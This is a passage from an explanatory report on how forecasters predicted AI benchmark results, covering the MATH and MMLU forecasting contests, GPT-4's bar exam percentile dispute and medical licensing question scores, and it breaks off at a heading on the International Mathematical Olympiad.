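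Averaging over many questions removes some of the noise. The 2024 paper cites work by Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends in the combined results of dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks. On this evidence, a forecast for all of MMLU should be more reliable than one for a single section, such as abstract algebra. A typical human exam covers one field and may have only a few dozen questions, so an AI's score on it is harder to predict than its score on a large, mixed benchmark.

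Researchers have since looked for substitute measures that track accuracy but change more regularly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates such measures from early in a training run to later in the same run. On SuperGPQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark at graduate level, the extrapolated curve fitted closely, with an average error of 0.035 on a normalized scale. On problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, the substitute tracked accuracy less reliably, with a correlation of 0.83. The paper attributes this to the problems being few and difficult. A developer can use a method like this to decide whether a run is worth finishing, but outside forecasters rarely see the measurements it requires.

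## MATH and MMLU: the first forecasting contests

MATH and MMLU were among the first academic benchmarks for which forecasters published probabilities years in advance, and enough of the target dates have passed to check those forecasts. Researchers led by Dan Hendrycks built both. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Models have to write out the answer, so guessing rarely works. According to Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group released the test, most people would score below 50%. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from high-school courses to professional exams.

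MATH was harder to forecast than MMLU. In 2021 the best system scored 6.9%, and there were almost no earlier results to extrapolate from.

### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt commissioned the first forecasts in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks were Something Something v2, a test of video recognition, and a version of the image-recognition test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system.

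Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide some forecasts could be, so participants could not always express high uncertainty.

A score counted if it appeared in a paper or in an official announcement from a lab, even if the model was unreleased. The rules excluded models that had trained on MATH's test questions or specifically on MMLU data. Metaculus later opened questions for the same dates and copied these rules, according to its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*.

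The crowd expected the best MATH score to rise to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that this was faster than he would have guessed. At least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

### The first result

On 30 June 2022, the day the first questions resolved, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. It scored 50.3% on MATH.

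| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

The crowd underestimated the results for both MATH and MMLU, which fell outside its 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more such intervals only about one time in twenty. On the other two questions, the crowd was close on video and slightly too optimistic about altered images.

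If Google had published a day later, the MATH record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high by about 6 percentage points. The crowd would still have underestimated progress on MATH, because it did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls that he and the experts he had talked to informally had also underestimated progress.

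### A forecast built from its parts

After this result, Steinhardt decided to make his own forecasts for June 2023 and publish his reasoning. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour session in which his research group listed what might raise the scores, looked up figures, and revised their estimates after discussion.

For MATH, they started from Minerva's 50.3% and estimated how much each likely improvement would add. The biggest possible gain was from improving how Minerva chose its answers. It wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer, which scored almost 17 points higher than a single attempt. But a smaller version of Minerva had found a correct solution at least once in 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, about 25 points above its majority-vote score. A better way to pick the right solution could therefore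 add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt found a gain of 8 easy to imagine.

He made similar estimates for other improvements, such as better prompts and more mathematical training data. Assuming that some large organization tried to improve on Minerva, his median estimate of the total gain was 21 points, which implied a score of 71%. He put the chance of a gain below 14 points at one in four and the chance of a gain above 28 at one in five.

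He also extrapolated from the best score's rise since March 2021, which he put at 2.9 points a month. At that pace, the score would reach 85.1% by June 2023. (He seems to have counted 15 months of progress instead of nearly 16, and the corrected figure is about 83%.) Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and again got 71%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the 60% was a guess. Assuming 80% would have given 78%.

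Steinhardt also estimated the chance that nobody would publish a better result. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 that had introduced a record-setting language model, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is *e*^(−1.7), or 18%. The same calculation for papers on mathematical reasoning, at about 1.1 a year, gives 33%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, allowing for some overlap between the two groups of papers and for developers who might not test their models on MATH.

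His combined estimate had a median of 71%, which he raised to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. His 80% interval ran from 55% to 90%.

For MMLU, he relied more on the trend, which was about 1.2 points a month. He started from 74.2% rather than Chinchilla's record of 67.5%, because Minerva had done much better than Chinchilla on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. Using Minerva's results for those subjects would add (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points, although no single model had reached the combined score. From there, continuing at three-quarters of the past pace gave 85%, while a list of further improvements gave 79%. His final median was 82%.

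### How the forecasts for 2023 did

In June 2023, GPT-4 held the MMLU record at 86.4%, and a version of it that OpenAI researchers had trained further held the MATH record at 69.6%. The table compares these results with the median forecasts from the summer of 2022 and with simple rules. The two trend rows use Steinhardt's monthly rates but start from the actual records.

| Forecast | MATH | MMLU | Average miss |
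|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% | 19.1 points |
| Trend at the full past rate | 85.1% | 81.9% | 10.0 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% | 9.7 |
| Trend with Steinhardt's slowdowns | 71.2% | 78.3% | 4.9 |
| Metaculus | 74% | 83% | 3.9 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% | 3.9 |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** | |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he ranks the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last. Hypermind's forecasters had about a month longer than he did and could have read his reasoning, which included a warning that 72.5% looked too low for MMLU. Flan-PaLM passed that figure in October 2022, two months after their forecasts closed. He thinks Hypermind did better than he did on MATH because its forecast was narrower and still included the result, even though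 its median was further off.

Extrapolating at the full past rate gave a forecast that was far too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU. Steinhardt's MATH forecast was more accurate than this extrapolation because he expected progress to slow. He also expected a slowdown on MMLU that did not happen, but he made up for this error by starting from 74.2% instead of 67.5%.

Two results are very little evidence of calibration, especially when both depend on the same model. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months later, both scores would probably have been lower, and Steinhardt might have looked too optimistic about both tests.

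Forecasts made just before the deadline are a poor measure of foresight. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the crowd's last median for MMLU in June 2023 was 86.6%, but GPT-4's score of 86.4% had been public since March. On MATH, the crowd did worse at the end than it had a year earlier. Its last median was 76.3%, with the middle half of the forecast between 70.7% and 79.5%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The crowd may have done worse because some forecasters expected a higher score from the OpenAI researchers to count. The researchers had reported that score, about ten points above the one that counted, by using a second model to pick the best solution, but they had used training data that the rules excluded.

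### Which of Steinhardt's reasons held

A forecast can be close by luck if errors in its reasoning cancel out. So Steinhardt went back to his list of improvements for MATH and estimated how much each had contributed. His estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3.

| Source of improvement | Predicted gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among several solutions | 8 points, possibly 25 | None that counted |
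| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training data in general | Not listed | 2 |

Steinhardt had identified most of the sources of improvement, but he was wrong about how some of them would work. For step-by-step reasoning, he had probably been thinking of better prompts. The OpenAI researchers instead had the model write solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them. They did this only to make the format consistent, but Steinhardt points to earlier work in which similar training had raised scores on another mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

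He had also assumed that a new record holder would at least match Minerva in every respect, but the OpenAI researchers gave their model extra training on only 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. And he forgot that larger models usually train on more data, which raises scores further.

His reasoning on MMLU held up better in one important respect, which was that he expected gains to come from general improvements in language models rather than work aimed at the test. GPT-4 set the record with five worked examples in its prompt and no special training. He gave a 20% chance that models would get better at looking up facts and that developers would use this on MMLU, but the record did not involve such an advance. He also expected better step-by-step prompting to help. Such methods existed by then, but nobody had published an official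 MMLU result using them. Forecasts based on what models could score will therefore sometimes be too high, because the question is about the score someone will report.

This review is weaker evidence than the scores because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, and Steinhardt already knew the total gain when he divided it up.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It focused on threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI, but also included questions on AI benchmarks. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters (generalist forecasters with top records in earlier tournaments), and the rest were experts in the tournament's subjects.

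Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed groups, updating their forecasts throughout. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants were also rewarded for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

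Despite these incentives, four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views on the large risks, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

On MATH, however, the superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round. Their initial 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, less than 5 points above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, though he says some may have run out of time. In the final round, at least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

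Steinhardt first assessed the tournament's forecasts in August 2023, before the 2024 results were known, by comparing them with the latest Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. He ranked Metaculus and himself above the experts, the experts above the superforecasters, and the superforecasters above Hypermind. He thought the experts had good medians but were probably too confident. For MATH, their median was 80%, close to his 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%.

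In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its own scoring of the 38 questions that had resolved by then. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
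| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These must be chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. On that reading, the outcomes were at about the experts' 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles and the superforecasters' 91st, 93rd and 80th. The experts were too low on all three tests, but none of these results would be unusual for a calibrated forecaster. The superforecasters did clearly worse, though not as badly as Metaculus had thought possible in 2023, because the outcomes for MATH and MMLU stayed below their 95th percentiles. (Both groups were much more surprised by the tournament's question on the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

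*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from Steinhardt's reviews that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin, because few had registered forecasts in 2021 and Steinhardt had only an impression of what the others expected. He suspects that researchers who register forecasts are more likely to be right. He also thinks that people take more care over a formal forecast with some money at stake than over a casual guess.

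The tournament's climate technology questions are another reason not to treat the experts' lead as proof of better judgment. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on those questions too, and were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable energy was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which was the right bias for AI benchmarks in those years. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

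### Forecasters against simple rules

Over the 38 questions, individual participants in the tournament did not beat the simple forecasts "no change" or "continue the trend". They did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat "no change", but they did not beat "continue the trend".

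The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" does well on such questions, but it did very badly on MATH and MMLU, where GPT-4 beat the mid-2022 records by about 19 points within a year. The pooled result therefore doesn't show that "no change" is a good forecast for a new exam.

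The trend's accuracy is harder to judge. At Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month, the best MATH score would have reached 100% before the end of 2023, so the trend would have predicted 100% for 2024, compared with the experts' median of 80%. The trend was closer only if the actual result was above 90%. The experts gave a 21.4% chance to a score at least as high as the actual result and only 5% to scores above 95%, so the tournament probably used a result in the high 80s. If so, the experts narrowly beat the trend, though they would have lost to it if the deadline had been a few months later.

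### Explanations for the misses

Steinhardt considered several reasons why the 2022 forecasts might have been bad even if progress was not surprising. For instance, the prizes were small, and the best forecasters may not have taken part. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

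Samotsvety had used a tool that allowed distributions of any shape, so Hypermind's interface cannot explain that miss either. Eli Lifland, who forecast in the Hypermind contest, thought the interface mattered more for the first MMLU question than for MATH. He had not used the maximum width for MATH, and thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with better tools. For MMLU, he saw a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. Rank in a contest also reveals little about absolute accuracy. Lifland reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* that he finished 70th of 146, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

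Hypermind's medians for 2023 may also have been too low because they included outdated forecasts. A reader of *AI Forecasting Two Years In* asked whether they included predictions from 2021 that had never been updated. Such predictions cannot have dominated on MATH, where the forecast for 2023 rose from 21% to 64.1%, but they may have contributed to the low figure for MMLU. Another reader, who had taken part in both contests, suspected that Hypermind had led less informed forecasters to guess too low by showing them the current scores.

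The same participant had declined to forecast MMLU because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So at least some of the forecasts for 2023 were about a result that already existed. Outsiders had to guess what OpenAI had achieved in private and whether it would publish in time.

The small number of questions is a better defense, at least against sweeping conclusions. The first round had four benchmarks and the second had two, and one company's model set both records in the second. The tournament added a third test, but a general advance in language models raises scores on all three. These contests are good evidence that forecasters underestimated language models between 2021 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about who forecasts best.

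### The dispute over calculators

In August 2023, a few weeks after the deadline for the 2023 question, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. This was 14.7 points above the June record, a gap larger than the error of any median forecast from summer 2022. Forecasters now needed to know whether a score obtained by running code would count for the 2024 question.

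The Metaculus question did not mention tools. In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, one of the people who had collected human scores for MATH argued that results obtained with tools should not count. Many contest problems have a limited range of possible answers, so a short script can try a thousand of them to find the one that works, which tests very little mathematical skill. The contests that inspired MATH ban calculators, and the researchers also banned them when they tested people. The same commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

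Others replied that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle contain its own calculator. The response was that exams ban certain tools but allow mental arithmetic, and that the same rule can apply to a model.

The first commenter had stated the ban in early 2022, but under a different Metaculus question. Steinhardt, who was to settle the MATH questions if the rules were unclear, had treated calculators as a legitimate source of improvement. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he gave a 50% chance that someone would try using a calculator if an industry lab published a paper on mathematics. So some forecasters may have been predicting scores with tools and others without them. The ambiguity did not affect the 2023 result, but it could have changed the 2024 result by more than the difference between good and bad forecasters.

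### Where the two tests stand now

*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users in December 2021 to forecast the best score by the start of 2025, and it resolved at 94.8%. The Hypermind crowd of 2021 had expected 52% by mid-2025. The Metaculus crowd of July 2022, which forecast the following year's score well, had expected 88% by mid-2025. That was at least about 7 points too low if the 94.8% score also met the rules of its question. The Metaculus crowd's latest median for June 2025 was 97.2%.

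On MMLU, the same Metaculus crowd had expected 88% in 2024 and 93% in 2025, and leading models now score above 90%. Both tests are saturated, meaning top scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish the best systems. On MATH, the record from the start of 2025 left at most about 5 points to gain, and errors in the answer key may account for some of them.

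## The bar and medical licensing exams

Forecasters made far fewer predictions about professional exams than about MATH and MMLU. Metaculus seems to have had no question specifically on the bar exam or the US medical licensing exam. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a review by a Manifold employee, discusses markets on GPT-4's launch date and on whether it would solve a probability puzzle, but none on exams. Two law professors made the best-known forecast at the end of a paper about GPT-4's predecessor.

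### A pass within 18 months

Most US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which has a maximum score of 400. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. The most common pass mark is 270.

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. They bought an official practice exam, which they thought the model was unlikely to have learned from, and ran it 107 times with seven kinds of prompt and various settings. The model did best when asked to rank its top three answers, getting 50.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. A raw score of roughly 60% is enough to pass in many states. GPT-3.5 nearly matched the students on evidence law (63% against 65%) but scored only 35% on criminal law, where they averaged 71%. The overall figure slightly overstates the model's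 performance because the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the results.

The correct answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Bommarito and Katz took this as a sign that the model had more legal knowledge than its score suggested. (Steinhardt had drawn a similar inference about Minerva on MATH.) They concluded that it was "quite possible" that a language model would pass the bar within 0 to 18 months. Katz was firmer in an interview for Chicago-Kent College of Law's *AI-Enabled*, saying that one would pass in that time.

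OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about ten weeks after the date on the earlier paper. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues had already tested a preliminary version on the whole bar exam, as described in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). It averaged 75.7% on the multiple-choice questions over 18 runs and beat the average human candidate in five of seven subjects. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the total as 297, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. OpenAI's own report gives 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing.

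The forecast was right, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that the low end of the range had proved accurate. But the forecast is hard to score because "quite possible" could mean 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36, or 80%, for 0.04. If the two researchers had spread their probability evenly over the 18 months, the pass would have come at about the 13th percentile, so they would have expected it somewhat later than it happened.

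The forecast was also easier than it looks. GPT-3.5 needed only about 10 more points on the multiple-choice half, and the researchers had heard anecdotes about GPT-4, which OpenAI already had but had not released. They did not predict the size of the improvement, which was 25 points. They also ran and graded the test that settled their prediction. On a forecasting site, someone else would normally do that, especially for essays.

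### The "top 10%" claim

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeated the 90th-percentile figure without saying which test takers GPT-4 was compared with. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI's report cites no source for its figure.

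In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the figure. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentions an online percentile chart, and the best match he found was from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most February test-takers have already failed in July, and they tend to score lower. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

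He therefore compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July figures come from Illinois charts. For the other two groups, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Official data put the average multiple-choice score of first-time candidates at 143.8, and examiners scale the written half to match, so he used 287.6 as the average total. He then calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass rate:

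σ = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, *μ* is the average, and *z* is the number of standard deviations from the average at which the observed share of candidates would fail. On the resulting curve, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below 298. GPT-4 therefore beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45% of those who passed. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which is the figure in its tables for a score of 300.)

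Martínez also questioned GPT-4's 140 points for writing. Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each question, train for the work and practice on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues, some of whom are lawyers, instead compared GPT-4's answers with published "good" answers from Maryland, and the marks those answers received are unknown. They knew which answers were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers who graded samples blind gave marks at least as high. If the true written score was 9 points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on the written half.

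GPT-4's results on other writing tests give some reason to doubt a large gain on bar essays. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on two Advanced Placement (AP) English exams, which US high-school students take for college credit, or on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Katz and colleagues had acknowledged that essay marks vary, but argued that an error large enough to turn the pass into a fail was unlikely because they used several reviewers. Martínez accepts that the marks would have to be very wrong to do that, because GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. He also repeated the multiple-choice test with 50 runs and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure.

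Oranje, writing in the bar examiners' magazine, was "surprised and disappointed" that such a system had not achieved a perfect score. His article also applies the 90th-percentile figure only to the multiple-choice half of the exam, an example of how easily the claim changed as people repeated it.

Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. The comparison with people who passed can't settle a claim about "test takers", because it leaves out everyone who failed. The 62nd or 68th percentile is the better estimate for that claim, and only the February chart supports "top 10%".

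### Why percentiles make poor forecasting targets

A forecaster who had predicted GPT-4's score of 298 exactly could still have been wrong about its percentile by more than 20 points. To predict a percentile, she has to predict the model's score and the scores of human test-takers. She also has to know which test-takers the source reporting the percentile will compare the model with.

In the middle of the human range, a small change in score can shift the percentile a lot. In Martínez's tests, GPT-4 answered 70.9% of questions correctly with a bare prompt and 79.5% with one that included worked examples. This moved it from the 70th percentile to the 95th among July candidates, and from the 48th to the 82nd among people who had passed. Score changes have less effect near the top of the scale, where going from a total of 360 to 370 adds only one percentile point on his curve for first-time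 candidates.

Human scores also change from year to year. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* gives the national average for the multiple-choice half as 142.4 in July 2025 and 140.7 in July 2026. Judging by Martínez's curve, a drop of that size would raise the percentile of a model with GPT-4's score by nearly three points.

Resolving such a forecast can be even harder. Illinois stopped publishing its charts when it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019, so a question that relied on them would have lost its source. On exams with only a few possible grades, each grade covers a range of percentiles. For example, OpenAI lists GPT-4's top grade of 5 in AP Biology as the 85th to 100th percentile.

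Some forecasting questions avoid part of the problem by using a threshold that an official body already applies. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher* (2020) is about the admission test for Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. At one point, the median forecast among 103 forecasters was December 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2024 to October 2027. For the bar exam, the natural equivalent is the pass mark or the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

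### GPT-4's exam results with and without images

OpenAI's exam table lists 34 results, including separate entries for different levels of the same test. It gives each one for GPT-4 with images and for a version that received only the text. The two versions got the same score in 25 cases, including the bar exam. These are the other nine:

| Exam | With images | Text only | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
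| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | 161 | 149 |
| SAT Math | 700 | 690 | 590 |
| GRE Quantitative | 163 | 157 | 147 |
| GRE Verbal | 169 | 165 | 154 |
| AP Microeconomics | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AP US History | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 36 | 38 | 24 |

GPT-4 with vision scored higher than the text-only version on seven exams and lower on two. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Vision is unlikely to explain the 4-point gain on GRE Verbal, which tests reading and vocabulary, and the text-only version did better on the AMC 10. The 6-point gain on GRE Quantitative, from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th, is easier to attribute to vision because that section includes charts and geometric figures.

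A forecaster in early 2023 could easily have overestimated how much image input would add. Most of these exams either have few questions with pictures or let a candidate answer many of them from the text. GPT-4 scored 75% with and without images on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a test for practicing doctors. (University entrance exams in mathematics and science often depend much more on their diagrams.)

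### Medical questions: from a pass to saturation

Doctors in the United States must pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Researchers usually test AI on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of that exam. Its test set has 1,273 questions. People need about 60% to pass, and researchers commonly use 87% as the human expert score.

Language models reached the pass mark on medical licensing questions in 2022. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) reports that OpenAI's Codex scored 56.6% on MedQA, below the pass mark, when it was given five worked examples and answered directly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, give 60.2% as the figure for 2022. Codex did pass on the professional medicine questions in MMLU, which also come from licensing exam material, with a score of about 70%.

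ChatGPT's scores soon afterwards on official sample questions for the three steps of the medical licensing exam were just as ambiguous, at 55.1%, 59.1% and 60.9%. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60% can easily score from 50% to 70% by chance. Yaneva, Jurich and colleagues at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the exam, gave ChatGPT each sample question three times to study how far such results carry over to the real exam.

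*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored almost 87% on each of two sets of official practice questions, compared with 54% and 59% for GPT-3.5. The researchers used simple prompts and did not let GPT-4 reason in writing before it answered.

The version of GPT-4 tested was text-only, although about one question in seven refers to an image or graph. The table gives its accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt.

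| Practice set | Text questions | Questions with missing images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (2,173 questions) | 89.5% | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| Sample exam (376 questions) | 87.8% | 79.6% | 86.7% |

GPT-4 got 70% to 80% of the image questions right without seeing the images. One question describes a man with heartburn after late meals and refers to a photograph of his esophagus, but his symptoms alone point to the answer. If GPT-4 had done as well on image questions as on text questions, its total on the self-assessment would have risen by only about 3 points. An overall score on these exams is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can read medical images.

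Gains after that were smaller. OpenEvidence, a company that makes a medical search tool, announced the first score above 90% on the licensing exam and later a perfect score. On MedQA in English, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports 89.3% for GPT-4o and 92.7% for GPT-5. In tests that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran in September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both reached 94.7%. All 14 models they tested passed, including one with only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They did not test Anthropic's models or Google's Gemini, so the best score at the time may have been higher. Stanford AIMS lists a 1,000-question version of the test as saturated in its database entry *MedHELM MedQA*.

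Forecasters don't seem to have published dated predictions for MedQA, but we can calculate what a trend line would have predicted. The two scores used here are 60.2% from 2022 and GPT-4o's 89.3%, dated to its release in May 2024. A logistic curve through these scores, with a 25% floor for guessing and a 100% ceiling, gives about 99% for June 2026, when Qwen 3.7 Plus came out. That is 4 points too high, whereas the same method was too low for MMLU in 2023. Predicting no change from GPT-4o's score would have been 5 points too low.

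Faulty answer keys may be part of the reason. If wrong official answers capped the score at 96%, the curve would give between 95% and 96%, within about a point of the result. The 96% is only a guess made with hindsight. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of such errors by selecting questions that all twelve of their main models missed and on which at least eight chose the same "wrong" option.

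### Contamination and altered questions

OpenAI checked the exams it gave GPT-4 for questions the model had seen in training, scored it again without them and reported the lower score. It found no such questions in the bar exam. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal work, objects that nobody can properly assess the result without details of the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. OpenAI's check is some evidence against contamination, but outsiders cannot repeat it, and a search for matching text can miss reworded questions.

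Later bar results don't settle the issue. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) gave GPT-4o 20 questions from a public sample booklet, and it got 15 right. Twenty questions are too few to show whether it was better or worse than GPT-4, and it may have seen them in training. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which trained models on bar questions, first tested them without this training for signs that they had already learned the answers. This check could not rule out earlier exposure to the test questions. Few results on the full exam have been published for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, perhaps because passing is no longer newsworthy. This scarcity would make a forecast of the best bar score in 2026 difficult to resolve.

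The evidence on medical questions is better. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests they had seen many of those before, although unusual options can also reveal the subject. But the models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on those they could. Memory of this kind also could not explain most of a very high score. If a model gets 94% overall and has memorized a quarter of the questions, it must still get at least (94 − 25) / 75 = 92% of the others right.

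Translating the questions also changes their wording. GPT-5 scored 92.2% on MedQA in French and 92.5% in Spanish, almost the same as in English, so it can't have been relying on the exact English text. It scored only 73.8% in Yoruba and 53.9% in Wolof, two West African languages. A MedQA forecast that doesn't specify the language could therefore be wrong by almost 40 points.

Question format also affects scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with special medical training lost the most. Some of this drop reflects the loss of help from the options, such as being able to rule out bad answers. But some questions are also less clear without their options, and another language model graded the answers. Doctors would probably score lower without the options too, but the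 study did not test any this way.

*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025) kept the MedQA material but changed the task. In one version, models had to judge whether the options included a correct answer. The scores appear to subtract the credit expected from guessing, since one weak model falls slightly below zero. GPT-4o fell from 78 on the ordinary questions to 33 on this version, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 88 to 63. The gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 30, so the standard test had greatly understated the difference between them.

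## The International Mathematical Olympiad: bets on a gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. More than 100 countries send teams of up to six. Forecasters published many more dated predictions about it than about the bar or medical exams, and most of these were about whether an AI would score high enough for a gold medal.

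### The contest and its moving cutoff

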